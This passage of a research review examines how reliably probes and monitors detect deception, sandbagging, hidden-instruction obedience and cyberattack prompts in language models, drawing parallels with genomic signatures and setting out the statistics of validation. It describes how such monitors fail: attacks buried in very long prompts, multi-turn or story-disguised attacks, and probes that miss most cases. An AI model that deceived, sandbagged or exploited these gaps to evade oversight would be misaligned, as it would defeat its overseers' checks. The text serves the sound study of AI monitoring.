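Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this probe on Llama 3.3 70B in much more realistic situations, including concealing insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. The test scenarios looked nothing like the training statements, so these results are evidence of transfer. But a probe that rarely flags ordinary chat may still flag many honest answers given under pressure, and this one did sometimes flag completely honest responses.

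Later in 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues published *Liars' Bench*, a collection of lies and honest answers by open models in a wider range of situations. Existing detectors often failed on it, particularly when nothing in the transcript revealed the lie. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model, at layers 20% and 66% of the way through. Their training data included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a separate dataset of deceptive answers, from which they used only outright fabrications. They tested the probes on four parts of *Liars' Bench*. For comparison, they trained a probe on half of each test set and scored it on the other half. The table shows AUROC at the earlier and the later layer.

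| What the lie consists of | Logistic probe trained on other data | Probe trained within the test set |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows an instruction to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human | 0.76, 0.84 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| It denies knowing the user's gender, which it was trained to keep secret | 0.40, 0.56 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| It chooses a wrong answer about hazardous science when the context is harmful | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.75, 0.82 |
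| It denies having hazardous knowledge | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.94, 0.95 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.93 |

The two columns differ in the activations the probes used as well as in their training data. The probes in the first column used activations averaged over the model's answer, while those in the second used the activation at the end of a follow-up exchange, in which the experimenters ask whether the last response was deceptive and fill in "No" as the model's reply. Moustafa and colleagues also trained a probe on this follow-up activation and tested it on the same four sets without training on them. It averaged 0.41. Comparing this with the second column's 0.93 is fairer because both use the follow-up activation, and it shows that this activation wasn't what made the second column so much better.

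The 0.93 is an upper limit on how well these probes detect lies, since they could also use cues specific to the dataset. More complex probes did not transfer better. One that could use products of pairs of variables averaged 0.42, and one designed to separate truth from grammatical negation averaged 0.48.

### Scores well below 0.5

An AUROC of 0.13 means that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer only 13% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the probe does separate lies from honest answers well, but it ranks them in the wrong order. Multiplying its scores by −1 would raise the AUROC to 0.87. Knowing to flip the sign requires labelled examples from the new dataset, because the original sign is right on other datasets.

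A small calculation shows how a probe can come to rank answers backwards. Suppose lies and honest answers in the training data differ by 1 unit in a direction related to deception and by 2 units in a direction related to format, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each. A difference-of-means probe with plenty of data uses w = (1, 2). If the classes in a new dataset differ by the vector g, then

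AUROC = Φ( w·g / (√2 · |w|) )

On data like the training data, g = (1, 2) and AUROC is 0.94. If format is unrelated to lying in the new dataset, g = (1, 0) and AUROC falls to 0.62. If lies in the new dataset tend to have the format that honest answers had in training, g = (1, −2) and AUROC falls to 0.17, even though the deception direction is the same in all three cases.

Moustafa and colleagues argue that their lowest scores arise because the model's internal representation of a direct fabrication is inverted compared with that of a false denial of hazardous knowledge. Kretschmar and colleagues had also found a reversal on the dataset of false denials, with an AUROC of 0.12 for Llama 3.3 70B, so it is not limited to one model. But the reversal may have a simpler cause. Fabrications are confident claims, whereas the lies in this dataset are claims not to know something, so a probe that associates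 lying with confident claims would rank the denials as honest even if no deception signal were inverted. Moustafa and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between their training and test data probably contributed.

In 2026 an independent researcher trained probes on each of three Apollo datasets, covering role-play, insider trading and sandbagging, and tested each probe on the other two, using five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. On held-out examples from the training dataset, the probes' mean AUROC for each model was between 0.88 and 0.91, but the mean over the 30 transfers to other datasets was 0.468. That average is close to chance only because good and reversed results cancel out. Nineteen of the 30 scores were at or above 0.5, while all five probes trained on role-play scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging. With 420 deceptive and 512 honest sandbagging examples,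 the standard error of a useless probe's AUROC is about 0.02, so chance does not explain these reversals.

Format could plausibly explain this result too. The role-play examples are free conversation, while the sandbagging examples are multiple-choice answers. A probe trained on the sandbagging examples separated them almost perfectly, even using the smallest model's activations. The small models only read answers that the 70B model had written, so their activations may contain no intention to deceive. For this reason, and because the training data differed, the test does not refute the original result for the 70B model. The researcher also recalculated Apollo's nine published AUROC values from the released scores and matched them exactly.

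The choice of layer may also have mattered. For transfer from role-play to sandbagging on Llama 3.1 8B, the independent test got 0.157 at a layer just over a quarter of the way through the model. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, got 0.606 with the same model and datasets at layer 15, about halfway through. They chose layer 15 because earlier work had found the best transfer there, so their score may be slightly optimistic.

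### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

For Google's cyberattack probes, researchers could identify exactly how the population had changed and repair most of the damage. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes without any long prompts. They set the thresholds on validation data that contained only short attacks and short harmless prompts unrelated to cybersecurity. The test data added jailbreaks, multi-turn conversations, harmless security questions and very long prompts. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. To make long attacks, the team placed a harmful request before, after or among whole codebases. The test therefore also measured whether the thresholds carried over to new kinds of prompt.

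| Probe design | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention within short windows, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
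| Highest-scoring token for each of 20 learned detectors | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

The failure in the first row comes from averaging scores over all tokens. Suppose a harmful request of 200 tokens scores +5 per token, and the other 900,000 tokens score −1 each. The prompt's average is −0.9987, almost the same as a harmless prompt's −1. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but one trained only on short prompts still spread too much weight over the harmless text.

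Taking the highest score solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because they contain more text that could trigger one. If every window of ten tokens independently had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a prompt of 100 tokens would raise a false alarm 0.001% of the time, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens would raise one 8.6% of the time. The best designs compromise by averaging scores within short windows and then taking the highest average. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked equally well but cost 22 times as much.

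The repair addressed only length. The windowed attention probe still missed 26% of the attacks spread over several turns and 42% of the attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story. Whether the probe works on new data therefore depends on the kind of data.

### Attempts to make deception probes transfer

Deception datasets differ in many ways at once, and researchers disagree about which differences matter most. Natarajan and colleagues attribute probes' failures on new datasets to the variety of deception itself. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the honest and deceptive instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the layer for only 2.7%.

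They then wrote pairs of instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure. Across ten test datasets, the probe trained on the original instructions averaged an AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on a small validation set, reached 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797. The gain was largest on a set of lies told under pressure, where AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697. In one example from this set, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answers a question about aircraft safety. The original probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions to lie outright did not.

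The 0.797 is somewhat too high because Natarajan and colleagues chose the specialised probes on the test data. To check how much of the advantage was luck, they chose the best probe on a random half of each dataset. That probe was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so much of the advantage is real. On artificial datasets built around a known kind of deception, the matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases. But probes trained on the test datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so specialised instructions closed only about a third of the gap. Specialised instructions also require a developer to know what kind of deception to look for.

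*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) emphasizes narrow training data more. In Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data but performed far worse when the style of the text changed. Adding varied styles to the training data restored mean AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles not in that data. This is strong evidence that a change in style alone can make a probe fail and that more varied training data can fix the problem. The study also found that probes failed to transfer between domains of deception, and that a poor choice of layer was not the reason. It may therefore be much easier to make probes work across styles of text than across kinds of deception.

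Some results suggest that different forms of deception share a signal. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on one template for eliciting deception and tested on another had a mean AUROC of 0.873 when both models came from the same family. Transfer between languages was even stronger and held up after controlling for prompt length. Transfer between model families held up less well under that control, and according to the paper, prompt structure partly explains the transfer across formats and families.

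Yoo and Skapars tried to isolate such a shared signal. They trained probes on role-play and tested them on sandbagging and on two insider-trading datasets, one of which consists of the model's reports to its manager. They found the 100 principal components of the role-play activations, which are the directions in which the activations vary most. Then they used labelled examples from the new dataset to search for a small subset of components that would make a role-play probe work there. The probe's weights always came from role-play. On average, 8 to 15 components were enough. On held-out examples, AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 for the insider-trading reports and from 0.606 to 0.832 for sandbagging.

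The role-play data therefore contained a direction that worked elsewhere, but neither ordinary training nor keeping the components that the role-play probe weighted most heavily had found it. The search that found it is useful mainly as a demonstration, because someone with labelled examples of the new kind of deception could train on them directly.

To do without those labels, Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the role-play examples at the two extremes of each component and judge whether the contrast would apply in other settings. A probe restricted to the 19 highest-rated components reached 0.881 on the insider-trading reports, achieving 78% of the labelled search's improvement. On sandbagging it reached only 0.662, or 25% of the improvement. The method helped least on sandbagging, the dataset whose population differed most from the role-play examples.

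## Permuted labels, random gene sets and random directions

Whether the data contain any signal about the label is a separate question from whether the chosen genes or direction are special, although a high score on new patients or new prompts seems to answer both. Researchers can test for a signal by shuffling the labels, and can test whether the chosen genes are special by trying other genes. A recent study of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, ran both tests and got different answers to the two questions.

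### A perfect score from ten arbitrary genes

Kolev, Naskinova and colleagues (2026), in *What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show*, trained a classifier on blood from 242 patients with sepsis and 42 healthy volunteers. After nested cross-validation, they fixed a ten-gene formula and tested it on 28 patients with septic shock and 25 healthy people from another study, which had used a different chip. The formula separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.000).

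They then ran a permutation test, shuffling the training labels 1,000 times. Each time, they rebuilt the classifier from scratch, including the choice of genes, and scored it on the second study's true labels. None of these classifiers reached 1.000. For the other control, they kept the true labels but drew ten genes at random from the 9,983 that both chips measure, and fitted the weights as before. They did this 2,000 times, and 12.5% of the random panels also scored 1.000. They repeated both controls on a harder task, telling sepsis from other illnesses in intensive care.

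| | Sepsis or healthy | Sepsis or other intensive-care illness |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the ten-gene signature | 1.000 | 0.73 |
| Shuffled labels that did as well | 0 of 1,000 | 3 of 1,000 |
| Average AUROC of random ten-gene panels | 0.960 | 0.659 |
| Random panels that did as well | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| The same, drawing only from the 300 genes that best separated the training groups | 67.6% | 15.8% |

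Random panels do so well because 83.3% of the genes differ significantly between sepsis patients and healthy people, so almost any ten include several useful ones. Larger panels include more, and 47.9% of random 50-gene panels matched a selected panel of the same size, compared with 4.4% of random five-gene panels. The selected list was unstable. When Kolev and colleagues repeated the procedure on 200 resamples of the training patients, it picked 109 different genes in total. The gene with the largest weight in the original formula reappeared in only 41.5% of the resamples, yet 199 of the 200 new formulas scored 1.000 on the second study.

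The ten genes may still be better than random ones. On the easy task, no signature could have beaten the random panels that scored 1.000. On the harder task, which is closer to the decision doctors face, the signature scored about 1.4 standard deviations above the average random panel, which is compatible with either luck or a modest real advantage.

The permutation test cannot rule out confounding. Shuffling breaks every link between labels and data, including links through confounders, so a classifier that relies entirely on a confounder will pass. In the second study, age and sex alone separated patients from healthy people with an AUROC of 0.884. The test therefore shows that gene expression carries information about who was in which group, but not that the information concerns infection.

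Shuffling labels is still a better way to estimate chance variation than a textbook formula. For a useless score on 28 patients and 25 healthy people, the formula gives the AUROC a standard error of 0.08, but the AUROCs from shuffled labels had a standard deviation of 0.248. This is probably because, when most genes differ between the groups, even weights fitted to meaningless labels produce a score that separates the two groups, with chance determining which group scores higher.

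### Why gene lists change

Breast cancer researchers had met the same problem two decades earlier. In *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues re-analysed data on 96 patients from the study by van 't Veer and colleagues. They ranked 5,852 genes by how strongly each correlated with whether the cancer spread within five years. Van 't Veer and colleagues had built their classifier from the top 70. Ein-Dor and colleagues also built classifiers from consecutive groups of 70 further down the ranking, and seven of these did as well as the top group, including one that used the genes ranked 701 to 770. The test set had only 19 patients, so some of the seven may have done well by chance. But 1,234 genes correlated with the outcome more strongly than chance would explain, enough to build many alternative signatures.

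The top 70 genes change with the choice of patients, as Michiels and colleagues also found with patients from this study. A correlation measured on n patients has a standard error of roughly 1/√n, or 0.11 for the 77 patients used to rank the genes, which is large compared with the best genes' correlations of 0.3 to 0.5.

Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, calculated that two breast cancer studies would each need several thousand patients for their lists to share half their genes. The number is so large because, by the rough formula, reducing the standard error from 0.11 to 0.02 takes 2,500 patients.

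Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, checked the forecast on 1,372 patients pooled from eight studies. Two 100-gene lists shared 1.3% of their genes on average when each was derived from 100 patients, and 16.6% when each was derived from 600. The second figure roughly agrees with the forecast of 20% for 500 to 800 patients. The overlap between separate studies would be lower, because two random sets of 600 out of 1,372 have many patients in common.

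Kim also found that signatures with few shared genes mostly make the same predictions. Two signatures agreed on 83% of new patients when each was built from 100 patients' data, and on 95% when each was built from 300 patients' data. Matsui (2013), in *Genomic Biomarkers for Personalized Medicine*, explains that one gene in a signature may merely represent a group of highly correlated genes. Another gene from the group can replace it if the data change slightly, with little effect on accuracy. Matsui therefore warns against confusing accurate prediction with biological insight.

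Kim's classifiers agreed with each other on 95% of patients, even though they were wrong about more than a third. If two of them made their mistakes independently, they would agree on only slightly more than half of the patients. They must therefore make mostly the same mistakes, which suggests that different genes carried much the same information.

### Random signatures and dividing cells

In breast cancer, the association between gene expression and survival largely reflects how fast the tumour's cells divide. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, first tested three signatures unrelated to cancer. One came from the blood of people who had laughed after a meal, one from the brains of mice that had lost fights, and one from skin cells at different places on the body. All three were significantly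 associated with survival in 295 breast cancer patients.

They then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Only 19 were significantly better than the random sets, and 11 were worse than the median random set. Over 90% of random signatures with more than 100 genes were significantly associated with survival, so a researcher who finds p < 0.05 for a signature that large learns almost nothing about the mechanism behind it.

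Venet and colleagues measured cell division with an index built from genes whose expression rises and falls with that of PCNA, a standard marker of dividing cells. Of the genes on the chip, 58% correlated with this index. Adjusting the expression data for the index removed almost all of the association with survival, for both published and random signatures. Some researchers had tried to rule out cell division as the explanation by deleting known cell-cycle genes from their signatures, but this failed because so many other genes also vary with it.

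*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* objects that the three unrelated signatures had modest effects and that Venet and colleagues tested them on only one group of patients. It also points out that they counted associations in either direction, whereas a biological hypothesis predicts one direction. These objections are somewhat persuasive against the laughter signature but less so against the main comparison. Venet and colleagues repeated that comparison on a second group of patients, where only about 30% of the published signatures beat the best 5% of random ones. A random signature that tracks cell division should also work on other breast cancer patients, because cell division predicts their survival too.

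Random genes do much worse in some other cancers. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* reports that, of more than five million random signatures tested, only 1,138 were significantly associated with outcome in all three validation groups, and none remained significant in a fourth after correction for multiple comparisons. Performance also depends on the label. Gormley, Dampier and colleagues (2007), in *Prediction potential of candidate biomarker sets*, found that random gene sets predicted fairly well whether a breast tumour had oestrogen receptors, while even carefully selected genes predicted relapse poorly. How well random genes do therefore has to be measured for each disease and each label.

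### Many directions for one label

These genomic papers don't study language models, but the toy model of the difference-of-means probe shows how the same thing could happen with activations. Suppose the difference between deceptive and honest text is spread evenly over all 4,096 numbers in an activation, with a total signal of length m = 4. If we divide the numbers at random into four groups of 1,024 and train a probe on each group with unlimited data, each group contains a signal of length 2, so each probe has an AUROC of 0.998. The probes have no numbers in common, so their directions are at right angles, but any two still agree on about 95% of texts.

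A team that had trained only one of these probes might claim to have found the model's "deception direction". This mistake would be harmless if the team only used the probe as an alarm, because any of the four probes works. But if the team deleted that direction from the activations, it might wrongly conclude that the model no longer represented deception, even though the other three probes would work as well as before.

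Real activations probably don't spread a signal this evenly, and it is an open question how many directions separate deceptive from honest text. But Fomin's probe for malicious prompts showed a similar redundancy, since it worked as well without some of its features.

### The dead salmon test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose readings predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks need a check against such false findings, since many of them produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

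The proposed test compares the real score with scores from null models, which are versions of the system that lack whatever the researcher claims to have found. The researcher runs the whole analysis on B null models and computes

p̂ = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.91 and is compared with B = 999 null models. If none of the null scores reaches 0.91, p̂ = 1/1,000 = 0.001. If 49 do, p̂ = 50/1,000 = 0.05. The added 1 counts the real score as one of the 1,000 scores. If the real system is no different from the null models, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so p̂ will be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. This holds for any B, but a smaller B raises the lowest possible p̂. With 20 null models, it is 1/21, or about 0.048.

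Both p-values in the sepsis study fit this formula. None of the 1,000 label shuffles matched or exceeded the observed AUROC, which gives 1/1,001, or about 0.001. Of the 2,000 random panels, 249 did, which gives 250/2,001, or about 0.125. The same AUROC has two very different p-values because the null models differ, so a p-value means little unless the researcher also states what was randomised.

Shuffled labels are one null model for a probe. If the data include several rewordings of the same lie, the shuffle should give them all the same label, or the null scores will vary too little. Another null model is a network with the same architecture but random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses this one to test probes that predict whether a film review is positive from the activations of BERT, an early language model. Probes on every layer of the trained model clearly beat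 guessing, but none was significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers were significantly better than probes on the random copies. The random copies do well because their activations still depend on which words are in the text.

A third experiment used probes that read the latitude and longitude of named places from Pythia-160M, a small language model. The researchers kept the trained word embeddings (the lists of numbers the model first uses to represent each token) and randomised only the layers after them, which let them measure what those layers add. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones.

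Randomised networks are an especially relevant null model for deception probes. A randomised network has no beliefs and no intention to deceive, so anything a probe detects in its activations must come from the text. If a deception probe did as well on randomised copies of a model as on the model itself, its score would not be evidence that it detects the model's own state. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks guard against a similar mistake.

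### Random directions are easy to beat

A control that takes less computation is to compare a probe with randomly drawn directions. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did this for a difference-of-means probe built from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair gave the same task, but one presented it as a real user's request and the other as part of an evaluation. They tested the probe on 100 real user requests and 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. In all six models, the probe's AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7, while random directions stayed close to 0.5 at every layer. They concluded that the separation is specific to evaluation awareness.

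The average AUROC of random directions is 0.5 for any two sets of prompts, so it can't show how much the sets differ. This is because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3, and a random draw is as likely to produce a direction as its reverse.

Individual random directions usually score close to 0.5 as well. In the toy model with m = 2 and 4,096 equally noisy directions, the best direction has an AUROC of 0.998. A random direction picks up only about 1/64 of the difference between the classes, since 64 is the square root of 4,096, and its AUROC is typically between 0.48 and 0.52. This would be true whether the two sets of prompts differed in evaluation awareness, topic or punctuation, so beating random directions shows only that the probe's direction is related to some difference between the sets.

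The random gene panels in the sepsis study were a much harder test because Kolev and colleagues fitted the panels' weights to the true labels. The laughter signature was also a harder test because it came from a real biological contrast. The equivalent control for a probe would be another probe trained on a different broad contrast, such as formal and casual style, or fiction and technical writing. A researcher could write 16 matched pairs for each of 99 such contrasts, build a probe from each in the same way, choose its best layer by the same rule, and test it on the same user requests and MASK prompts. If 20 of these probes scored at least as high as the evaluation-awareness probe, p̂ would be 0.21. A style contrast has no natural "evaluation" end, so the researcher should fix each probe's sign by a coin toss beforehand. Keeping whichever sign scores better would favour the controls. Critics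 raised this objection about direction against Venet and colleagues.

Heidari and colleagues did not run such a comparison. They acknowledge that their two sets of test prompts also differ in topic, style and length, but they think the probe is unlikely to rely on these differences because the 16 training pairs were matched for them. Matching does make that less likely, but an average over 16 pairs still contains noise and traces of the particular words used, and any part of it that aligns with a difference between the test sets will affect the score. Many MASK prompts also give the model a role and tell it what to conceal, which ordinary user requests seldom do. In one of the six models, averaging the probe's score over all tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 in the middle layers, and they note that the sign of the separation there depends on the benchmark. The sign should not change if the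 direction purely tracked evaluation awareness.

### Passing a null test is not enough

A test that rejects every null model can still leave the interpretation of a result open. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows this for the features of sparse autoencoders trained on small language models. Researchers often name a feature after whatever is unusually common where it is active. In this paper, a feature's "concept" was a next token, and the feature passed the test if that token was more than four times as common where the feature was active as it was overall. All 16 null features failed, including random directions, scrambled features and noisy copies of real ones.

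The researchers then removed the contribution of each of the 600 real features that passed most strongly from the activations. If a feature does what its name implies, removing it should harm predictions of its concept more than other predictions. This happened for 45% of the 405 features with enough data, compared with 0.5% of control features that were about equally active but had other concepts. A high score on the naming test is therefore informative, but more than half of these features lacked this further support.

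Some of those features may have real effects that the removal test missed. To check the test's sensitivity, the researchers applied it to directions constructed to influence a given concept. In the smaller of the two models, 90% of these directions passed, compared with 40% of the accepted features. In the larger model, the constructed directions often had the wrong effect, so the researchers could not use them to validate the test. A second test switched features on where they are normally inactive, and 70% of the features passed at least one of the two tests.

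The 16 null features were also easy to reject, since even the noisy copies had lost most of their association with the concept. A null test rules out only the explanations that its null models reproduce. A deception probe could outperform shuffled labels, randomised networks and 99 style contrasts and still be detecting something that accompanies deception in the test data, such as pressure in scenarios that encourage lying.

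## How little a few dozen positive cases can prove

A null test can show that a classifier's score is unlikely to be luck, but not how accurate the classifier is. Even an error estimate free of selection bias and leakage can be too imprecise to show that. A classifier with a true error rate of 20% will make between 5 and 15 errors on 50 new cases about 95% of the time, so its measured error rate could easily be 10% or 30%.

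### Estimated error and true error

Dougherty (2008), in *On the Epistemological Crisis in Genomics*, illustrated the problem with 203 lung tumours, 139 of them adenocarcinomas. Each of 10,000 trials drew 50 tumours at random, used a t-test to pick 20 of 2,000 genes, and trained a classifier that gives a new tumour the majority label of its three most similar training tumours. Five-fold cross-validation on the 50 tumours, repeated five times, gave the estimated error, and the error on the other 153 tumours served as the true error. The two had a correlation of 0.04, so a team with only its own 50 tumours could not have told whether its classifier was better or worse than the others.

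Dougherty goes too far in calling such a classifier "meaningless". If all 10,000 classifiers had a true error of about 15%, the estimates could be close to the true errors without being correlated with them. The design also lowers the correlation. A draw of 50 that includes many hard-to-classify tumours leaves fewer of them among the other 153, so it tends to have a high estimated error and a low "true" one.

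The finding does not depend on this one experiment, however. Hanczar, Hua and Dougherty (2007), in *Decorrelation of the True and Estimated Classifier Errors in High-Dimensional Settings*, often found a severe loss of correlation in simulated data as well as real data. The correlation was much stronger when they fixed the right genes in advance than when they selected genes from the data or used all of them. It matters because of how the variances combine:

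Var(estimate − truth) = σₑ² + σₜ² − 2ρσₑσₜ

Here σₑ and σₜ are the standard deviations of the estimated and true errors, and ρ is their correlation. When ρ is near zero, the last term nearly disappears and the estimate is less accurate.

*Estimating misclassification error* points out that part of the mismatch arises because the true error is defined as that of one trained classifier, while cross-validation measures the training procedure. But a developer deploys one particular probe and needs to know that probe's error.

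A permutation test can show that a classifier beat chance, but not by how much. Dougherty describes a simulation with 40 samples in which the p-value hardly changed across the range where most error estimates fell.

### Cross-validated predictions are not independent

Researchers sometimes compute a confidence interval from 100 cross-validated predictions with the textbook formula for independent tests, which makes the interval too narrow. The predictions aren't independent because each patient is a test case in one round and a training case in the others, so one patient's label affects the predictions for other patients. In leave-one-out cross-validation on 100 patients, any two training sets share 98 of their 99 patients, so the classifiers are nearly identical and their errors are correlated.

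Lusa, McShane and colleagues, in *Appropriateness of some resampling-based inference procedures for assessing performance of prognostic classifiers*, measured the effect on simulated patients whose 10,000 genes were unrelated to survival. They correctly chose the genes afresh in every round, then ran a standard test for an association between predicted and actual outcomes. At the 5% level, the test should find an association in 5% of datasets.

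| Patients | Cross-validation | Datasets with a "significant" association |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | leave-one-out | 20% |
| 50 | leave-one-out | 31% |
| 100 | leave-one-out | 41% |
| 500 | leave-one-out | 55% |
| 100 | ten-fold | 21% |
| 100 | five-fold | 14% |

Adding patients made leave-one-out worse, probably because the training sets overlap even more. With 100 patients, the useless classifier looked good in somewhat less than half of the false findings. In the rest it looked worse than guessing, a result that researchers would be unlikely to publish. The problem shrinks when the signal is strong. Nominal 95% intervals for the association missed the true value about 5% of the time, as intended, for classifiers that misclassified 20% of patients, but 22% of the time for classifiers that misclassified 37%.

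Later work found similar failures outside genomics. In one example in *Cross-validation* (2021), the usual formula underestimated the variance by a factor of 2.65, which made the intervals too narrow by a factor of 1.6. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found that nominal 95% intervals for 1,833 datasets covered the true value about 55% of the time. A standard correction for overlapping folds raised coverage to about 76%.

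Lusa and colleagues recommend a permutation test of the whole procedure if the only question is whether a classifier beats chance. A separate test set is the simplest way to get an interval around its accuracy. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) found that averaging over repeated splits makes an estimate steadier, but averaging can't add positive cases to a dataset that has few.

### What a test without misses rules out

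Suppose a developer tests a finished probe on n independent dangerous cases and it flags them all. If the probe's true miss rate is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) and n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q)

With n = 20, the bound q is 0.139, so a probe that misses 14% of dangerous cases still has a one-in-twenty chance of catching all 20. To lower the bound to 1%, the developer needs 299 cases without a miss (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, rounded up). When q is small, it is close to 3/n.

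The same formula applies to false alarms. To show that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs 2,995 harmless cases without an alarm. A single error raises the requirement by more than half:

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

Bonás and colleagues chose a layer for Qwen3.5-9B using data with only two unsafe responses. A probe that caught both could still have a true miss rate as high as 78%.

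A few dozen cases can be enough to show that a monitor is bad. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Xueping Gao (2026) tested probes that predict whether an AI agent will obey instructions hidden in the tool results it reads. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 over individual runs. But with a threshold set beforehand to keep false alarms below 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. By the formula above, that result is hard to reconcile with a recall higher than about 8%.

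Setting a threshold also requires enough harmless cases. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate would stay below a chosen limit, Gao needed at least 59 independent harmless cases for a 5% limit and 29 for a 10% limit, by the same formula. Another of Gao's experiments, on an agent operating business software, had only 23 harmless cases, so the procedure set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao declines to report this as a false positive rate of zero.

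All these bounds assume that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the probe will be used on. In the hidden-instruction experiment, 100 harmless cases were enough to set a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 10%, yet two of the monitors raised false alarms on 19% and 20% of the 75 harmless test cases. Gao calculates that chance alone would produce a rate of 19% or higher only about 0.2% of the time, so the test cases probably differed from those used to set the threshold. The assumption is even harder to meet for deception, because nobody has a random sample of the deceptions a future model might attempt.

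### Many examples from one template

A developer who needs 299 dangerous transcripts might write 15 scenarios and have a language model produce 20 versions of each. If the probe catches one version of a scenario, it will probably catch the others, so the 300 transcripts contain much less information than 300 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that account for such clusters, which also occur when a benchmark has several questions about one passage. If the scores within a cluster are perfectly correlated, the cluster counts as one observation.

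For clusters of equal size m, a common approximation for the effective sample size is

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is now the correlation between results within a cluster. The table applies it to the 300 transcripts, assuming that the probe misses none.

| Correlation within a scenario | Effective n | Approximate upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 103 | 3% |
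| 0.5 | 29 | 10% |
| 1 | 15 | 18% |

If a probe misses no positive cases, the developer cannot estimate ρ, because there are no misses to check for clustering within scenarios. The cautious choice is to use the number of scenarios as the sample size instead of the number of transcripts.

The same limit applies to claims about new kinds of lies based on the 28 families of transcripts that Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled. Even if a probe worked on each family after training on the others, and the families were a random sample of all kinds of lies, the probe could still fail on up to 10% of kinds.

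### When danger is rare

Suppose one interaction in 100,000 is dangerous, and a probe catches 95% of the dangerous interactions and flags 1% of the harmless ones. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set their deception probe's threshold to give the same 1% false positive rate. Among ten million interactions, the probe would catch 95 of the 100 dangerous ones but also flag about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 1,050 would be real.

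The share of alarms that are real is called precision. If π is the share of cases that are dangerous, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

On a test set that is half dangerous, π is 0.5 and the same probe has a precision of 99%, mostly because of how the researchers assembled the set. They can still use such a set to measure r and f, but they need an estimate of π from elsewhere to predict precision in use. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible values of π, since π is rarely known exactly.

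If one case in 100,000 is dangerous, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 105,000 for half of the alarms to be real. Confirming a rate that low takes about 315,000 independent harmless cases without a false alarm. A company with millions of users can collect that many from ordinary traffic. Dangerous cases are much harder to find, so the miss rate will usually be less certain than the false positive rate.

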